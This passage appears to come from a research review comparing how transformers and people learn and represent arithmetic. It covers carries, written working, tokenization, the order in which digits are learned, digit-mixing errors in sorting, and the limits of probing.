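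This account applies to any network that predicts one token at a time, so it concerns the training method more than the transformer. It may be less relevant to models that are trained with reinforcement learning on complete solutions, or to models that write out their working. Baeumel and colleagues exclude both from their argument.

The architecture still influences which solution a network finds. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to detect whether all 20 bits in an input were 1, using training data in which the last five bits were always 1. The network could have ignored those five bits, but it was right every time in a test where one of them could be 0. For a transformer, searching the whole input for a 0 is simpler than searching part of it. Fully connected networks, which have no attention, did not generalize this way. If what counts as simple differs between two kinds of neural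 network, it may well differ between networks and people too.

### Which aids people and networks share

Calculating the units first helps both people and networks because carries always move from right to left. A person with paper can write the units first and still place them on the right, but a transformer can calculate the units first in its answer only by also putting them first.

Written working also helps both people and transformers, but for partly different reasons. People benefit because they have less to remember. A transformer can always look back at its input, so it benefits mainly from being able to do more steps in sequence. Even working that contained random digits, which would not help a person, helped small networks learn addition. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that extra tokens with no content can increase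 what a transformer is able to compute.

Being able to look back is important for networks too. Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can't evaluate formulas with the kind of written working that is enough for a transformer. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into one internal state, a little like a person who hears a problem read aloud.

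Place-value markers show which digits belong together, as columns do when people line up numbers. A transformer may need a label on every digit to get the information that people see at a glance from the columns.

Token boundaries have only a loose counterpart in human notation, the commas in a number like 1,234,567. Commas make the groups easier for people to read, but people can see each digit without them. Commas seem to have helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently, by changing how the tokenizer split the number.

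The largest difference is that people have a limited memory span, while a transformer can attend to its whole input. A person would find it tedious to work out which of 52 symbols occurs most often in a row of 60 without keeping a tally. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to do this on sequences of at most 10 symbols, and the median network still got half of the 60-symbol sequences right without writing out any intermediate steps.

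However, a network that has access to every symbol may still fail to find the right one. In another of their tasks, the network had to copy a sequence. Networks trained on up to 40 symbols copied 50 perfectly when every symbol was different, because they could find the last symbol they had written and read the one after it. They failed on sequences longer than those in training when the sequences consisted of only two symbols, repeated in varying order. A symbol no longer identified its own place, so the network had to keep track of positions, which people also find hard in a long row of zeros and ones, though they can mark their place with a finger.

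Networks and people therefore have different limits, but they don't necessarily need different notation. The same aid can help both if it simplifies the task for both, as units-first calculation does. Where transformers need something extra, such as a letter in front of every digit, changing the network can remove the need.

### Whether to expect human-like representations

The order in which networks learn to add gives some reason to doubt that they come to represent numbers as people do. A person learning column addition masters the units first, whereas the small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained learned the highest digit first. So did Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on a large amount of human text, when they fine-tuned it. Adding written working that split each number by place value changed the course of learning but did not produce the human order.

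Their sorting experiment suggests that networks may not treat a number as a single item. Given a list containing 6589 and 6682, a network sometimes wrote 6582 and 6689, which combine digits from both. Such mixtures appeared in 6.6% of the answers when the units digits were in the opposite order to the hundreds digits, as in this example, and in 3.6% when the two orders matched. A person sorting a list on paper is unlikely to make this mistake, because they move whole numbers.

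They also extended arithmetic word problems with up to six more clauses, each adding another number to the total. All ten language models they tested became less accurate as the problems got longer. This is weaker evidence of a difference from people, because the models often left out a number or counted it twice, which people also do.

People and networks may have similar representations because they face the same arithmetic. Neither can add reliably without information about carries, and a small network trained on long additions attended to the current column and the previous one, much as a person does. But arithmetic problems often have more than one correct method, and Charton's networks found common divisors without Euclid's algorithm.

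Some similarities between networks and people may come from human notation rather than the arithmetic. Language models store decimal digits in a form that probes can read, and people find round decimal totals easier even when they add in their heads. Both have had far more practice with base 10 than any other base. Networks trained only on addition in base 15 developed features that suit base 15, so the decimal features are not evidence that networks and people share a natural way of thinking about numbers.

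It is therefore reasonable to expect networks to be more alike in what they represent than in how they learn and compute it. If every correct method needs a certain quantity, such as a carry, a successful network must represent some equivalent of it. The order in which the network learns such quantities and the method it uses to compute them depend much more on its architecture and training examples. Finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network learned it, since probes can also succeed on untrained networks. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's base 8 experiments, probes did better on a trained encoder than on a random one only for properties that combine several digits, such as the leading digit of the answer.
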